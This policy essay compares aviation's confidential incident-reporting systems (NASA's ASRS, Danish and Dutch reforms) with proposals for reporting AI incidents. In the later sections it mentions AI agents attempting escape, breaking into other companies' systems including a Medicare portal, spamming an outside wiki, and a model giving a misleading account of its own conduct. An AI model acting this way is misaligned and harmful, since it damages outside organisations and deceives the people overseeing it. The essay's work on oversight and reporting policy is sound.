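### How many reports arrive

The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). American pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics voluntarily send it accounts of mistakes and hazards. NASA, the US space agency, runs the system, and the FAA, the aviation regulator, helps pay for it. In February 2026 NASA received 8,846 reports, just over half of them from airline and air-taxi pilots.

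In May 1975 the FAA launched a scheme to collect the reports itself. It promised not to discipline people who reported, but most aviation organisations distrusted the agency and opposed the scheme. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over in April 1976. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) cites testimony to Congress that reports then increased about tenfold. The FAA had offered leniency both before and after the change, so much of the increase probably came from having people report to NASA instead. Some may have come because the aviation organisations had agreed to recommend the new system to their members.

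Later growth is harder to interpret. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the system received about 400 reports a month early on and 8,841 a month in 2023. AIN (2025), an aviation news service, puts the 2025 average at 11,000 a month. The main protections have changed little since 1979, so heavier air traffic and easier filing probably explain more of this growth than confidentiality does. Reports also fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded many aircraft, although nobody had weakened the protections.

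Denmark is more informative because it first required disclosure and later banned it. In 1997 the country's freedom-of-information law forced the aviation regulator to disclose the contents of its incident reports. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of the regulator's directors. Parliament then passed a law, in force from August 2001, that made reporting compulsory, barred the authorities from disclosing reports and protected the people who filed them from prosecution.

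Reports from pilots rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). GAIN Working Group E, an aviation group that studied how organisations encourage reporting, counted 980 reports from air traffic controllers in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. But most of the 980 concerned kinds of event that controllers had not previously reported. A fairer comparison is the number of reports of aircraft passing closer together than the rules allow, which rose about threefold, from 15 to between 40 and 50. The effect also lasted, with the regulator receiving about 3,700 reports a year from all sources up to March 2007.

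The Danish law introduced a legal duty and two kinds of protection at once, so the increase cannot be attributed to confidentiality alone. The fall after 1997 is better evidence of confidentiality's effect, because it followed disclosure alone. A Dutch case suggests that fear of prosecution also reduces reporting. In 1998 a Delta airliner at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport had to abandon its take-off because a Boeing 747 under tow was crossing the runway. Prosecutors took the controllers to court, and the court found three of them partly to blame but did not punish them. Controllers then filed 50% fewer reports, according to the aviation journalist Moxon.

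The older American case that supporters of immunity sometimes cite is much weaker evidence. From 1968 the FAA granted immunity to pilots who reported near collisions. Eisenbraun writes that reports fell dramatically after the agency withdrew it about a year later, but he gives no figures. FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* also shows that the immunity lasted until the end of 1971. Even without that case, the Danish and Dutch figures make a good argument that exposure and punishment reduce reporting. Those figures come mainly from aviation authorities, not controlled studies, but *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* (Dekker and Laursen, 2007) describes the same pattern, with reports dropping sharply or stopping altogether when a court case threatens to expose the contributors to a confidential system.

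### What the reports contain

Crashes are a poor source of information about human error because they are rare, the crew often die, and survivors may face lawsuits if they admit a mistake. Reynard points out in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, written when he directed ASRS, that confidential incident reports avoid all three problems. More than 70% of the reports ASRS received in its first 19 years involved human error, and most contributors described their own mistakes frankly.

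Reynard also thought that compulsory reports tend to be superficial because people fill in the form and worry about how the authorities will use it. But he was defending a voluntary system that he ran, and he gave no measured comparison. Denmark's regulator, however, considered its compulsory system a significant improvement on the voluntary one it replaced. Dekker and Laursen cite earlier research showing that confidential reports are more candid, which suggests that confidentiality may matter more to quality than whether reporting is compulsory.

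Part of the benefit comes from reports being confidential but not anonymous. NASA's analysts know who filed a report until they remove the name, so they can call to ask what the person saw or thought, which they couldn't do with an anonymous report. In 1979 they wanted to call the people behind about 16% of reports and reached about 70% of those people.

Candid reports can still mislead about where the danger is. In 1969 the FAA found that most of the hazardous near collisions pilots had reported for 1968 took place in busy airspace near large airports with air traffic control. The NTSB, which investigates accidents, studied the 38 actual collisions of 1968 and found that most happened in quiet airspace, at or near airports without air traffic control. *FAA History Lesson* (2007), a post on the aviation blog Get the Flick, quotes both findings from the FAA's official chronology. Pilots may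 have reported more near collisions where there was more traffic to see, or where a controller might also have noticed them. Reports about AI agents could be skewed in the same way, with most coming from the companies and test environments that have the best monitoring.

SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns that NASA's reports are not a statistically valid sample, though people often treat them as one. The reports can show that a hazard exists, but not how common it is.

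### Whether flying became safer

Reports have led to specific fixes. In the late 1970s, controllers at Las Vegas cleared a pilot to descend to 3,500 feet over terrain where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800. The pilot's report was the second of its kind, so NASA alerted the FAA, which changed its procedures. In 2023, after a report about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport promised to paint a larger cross on a closed stretch of pavement. Nobody can say whether either change prevented a crash, and NASA calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable".

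Denmark has the best figures on a safety problem. Its regulator learned from the reports that pilots were straying onto runways, mainly during leisure flights at one airport with a complicated layout. It began a campaign in the autumn of 2002. Reported cases in private aviation rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell each year to 9 in 2006. The rise may only mean that the campaign had taught pilots to report such cases. The later fall is more encouraging, because the overall volume of reports held steady. But the figures cover only reported incidents, and Christensen does not say how many private flights there were each year.

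When voluntary reports to the Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF) declined in 2025, the foundation suggested that flying might have become safer or that employees might have stopped taking part. ACSF (2026) later concluded that it could use its data to identify where risk was concentrated, but not to measure how much the risk had changed.

A high volume of reports does not guarantee safety either. The Washington collision of January 2025 happened in airspace whose design, the NTSB found, had posed an intolerable risk. NASA can alert the authorities to a hazard but cannot correct one. According to Rosenkrans (2011), in *Partners and Programs*, analysing large collections of reports may take years to reduce a risk across the whole system, whereas early signs suggested that investigating single near collisions worked faster, though sometimes only locally.

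### The price of immunity

The FAA came to think it had granted too much immunity. Its head, Langhorne Bond, told Congress in 1979 that the agency had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, but that immunity had blocked another 116. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. Bond also said the FAA had learned little new from the reports.

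John Burton, the congressman who chaired the hearings, challenged the figures. In about 28% of the blocked cases the FAA had not checked with NASA within the required 45 days, and in another 40% he found faults in the agency's own equipment or procedures. The remaining cases were still a real drawback of immunity, and its supporters admitted that some people abused it.

The two sides agreed on a narrower promise, which still applies with small changes. The FAA may record a violation, but it does not impose a fine or suspend a licence if the person meets four conditions:

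- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it.

A separate rule bars the FAA from using a report in any enforcement action, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. Reynard thought a reporting system could succeed without the waiver of penalties but not without this rule. The number of reports kept growing after the compromise, so the system did not need the broad immunity its supporters had defended.

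The Moran bill in Congress would protect AI developers' reports but leave companies liable for the underlying event, in line with Reynard's view. However, the bill has no general exception for serious harm. In aviation, NASA passes any report of an accident to the NTSB with the reporter's name, and the reporter loses the protection. If legislators applied that rule to AI, a developer could report a blocked escape attempt without fearing that a regulator would use the report against it, but it would lose that protection if it reported that its agents had broken into another company.

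### From thousands of pilots to a few companies

NASA lists health care, firefighting, construction and cybersecurity among the American fields that have created similar reporting systems. This shows that the model appeals to other professions, but not that it has increased reporting or reduced harm there. Cybersecurity is the closest of these fields to AI, because the organisation that must admit a failure is often a company with customers and shareholders. US law requires publicly traded companies to disclose material cybersecurity incidents, so it doesn't rely on confidentiality alone.

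The aviation evidence is about individuals. A pilot who reports to NASA is mainly protecting a licence, and can report without asking the airline. An AI developer decides through managers and lawyers, and has different concerns, such as losing customers or revealing a training method. A promise not to prosecute may influence an air traffic controller who fears prosecution much more than it influences a company mainly concerned about publicity before a share sale. The Danish and Dutch figures are therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI or Google would respond to the same promise.

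Some evidence from AI supports the same conclusion as the evidence from aviation. Companies privately told METR about incidents for its Frontier Risk Report, and OpenAI showed METR and Redwood more than a thousand transcripts that it did not publish. But these companies had agreed to take part, so we cannot infer from their conduct what a reluctant developer would do.

Anonymity is also harder to provide for AI reports than for aviation reports. Aviation organisations insisted that airline names and aircraft makes and models be removed from the database of NASA's system before they would support it. Thousands of crews fly similar routes, so a report without those details could have come from almost any of them. Only a few companies train frontier models, so readers could often identify the company from an unusual incident even if the report didn't name it. Removing the model's version would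 disguise the company slightly better, but other developers need that detail to judge whether their own models have the same fault.

The causes of an AI incident are also harder to report. A pilot who descended too early can often explain that he misread a chart or misheard an instruction. According to Ezell and colleagues, scientists have only a preliminary understanding of how some training and design choices produce bad behaviour in AI. A developer can ask a model why it acted as it did, but Anthropic had to withdraw its first account of Mythos 5's conduct because it had relied on what the model wrote. An honest report may therefore describe what happened accurately and still be wrong about why. To check the explanation, investigators need the transcripts and training records, the materials developers least want to publish. For AI, the need to give investigators these materials is probably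 a better argument for confidentiality than the hope of persuading companies to confess.

### Confidential records and published lessons

Aviation's reporting systems publicise hazards while keeping people's identities secret. At NASA, two analysts screen each report within five working days and decide how much further work it needs. They can call the reporter for details. They then remove anything that would identify the reporter, return the part of the form that carried the name, and destroy the original. Selected reports go into a public, searchable database, and the analysts print extracts in a monthly newsletter. If a report reveals an urgent hazard, they alert the organisation that can correct it.

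If broad AI rules brought in large numbers of trivial reports, as some fear, an AI office could sort them much as NASA does, provided it had enough experts to do the first reading. NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued about 8,150 alerts, or roughly one for every 280 reports. It keeps the rest because its staff have found that a report that looks trivial by itself can help reveal a serious problem when others describe something similar.

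Publishing the lesson without the details of the case would work well for some AI incidents. After Anthropic found its first break-ins, every developer could have been alerted to check its tests for fictional targets that shared a web address with a real company, without being told whose model had attacked whom. This would work less well for a behaviour that came from one company's training, because explaining the lesson may mean revealing what the company wants to keep confidential.

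Destroying the originals, as NASA does, would be a mistake for AI. An investigator may need to rerun an agent from the middle of its transcript months later, after a similar incident at another company. The full records should stay with the developer or in secure storage, under a rule against deleting them.

Who receives the reports also matters. The FAA's first scheme failed largely because pilots did not want to confess to the agency that could punish them. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has the same problem, because the head of the FTC helps lead it. NIST is more like NASA, because it writes standards and does not prosecute anyone.

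Denmark's rules on shared incidents could also be applied to AI. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller keeps his protection only if he reports it too, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024). The American compromise of 1979 has a similar effect, because it protects only the person who files. If a test went wrong at a contractor, such a rule would give both the contractor and the developer a reason to report promptly, since either might report and a report would protect only the one that filed it. Officials would also receive two accounts to compare.

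A confidential report should not be kept from the organisation whose system an agent entered. In Danish aviation, the next crew can be warned without revealing a controller's name. But the administrators of Australia's Medicare could not have secured their portal if OpenAI had told only a confidential office and that office had told no one else. The office receiving the report would need both permission and a duty to warn the affected organisation.

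### Employees who report

Airline employees can report to NASA without their employer's consent. AI companies' employees have much less protection. California's SB 53 protects only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for taking information to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can deal with it, if they reasonably believe that it reveals a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally, and send them monthly updates on the company's response.

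These provisions would probably not have protected the OpenAI employees who told Reuters about the German wiki. The law does not list journalists as recipients, and agents filling a programming wiki with messages is far from catastrophic. An engineer outside the safety team who noticed the edits would not have been covered at all. Of the two main bills in Congress, only the FRONTIER Act would help such people, because its confidential channel is open to anyone and covers some events below SB 53's threshold.

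A confidential channel helps only if the employer cannot work out who used it, which is hard to ensure when only ten people have seen a transcript. Danish law makes it an offence to break the promise of confidentiality. At Naviair, the company that runs Denmark's air traffic control, reports go into a locked compartment that only the safety investigators can open. They may give a reporter's name to management only in cases of diminished competence, gross negligence or substance abuse. An AI office could adopt similar limits. It could also conceal an employee's tip by making a broader request, such as asking a developer for every case in a six-month period in which an agent had posted on an outside website. The company would then have to produce the records without learning which case had prompted the request.
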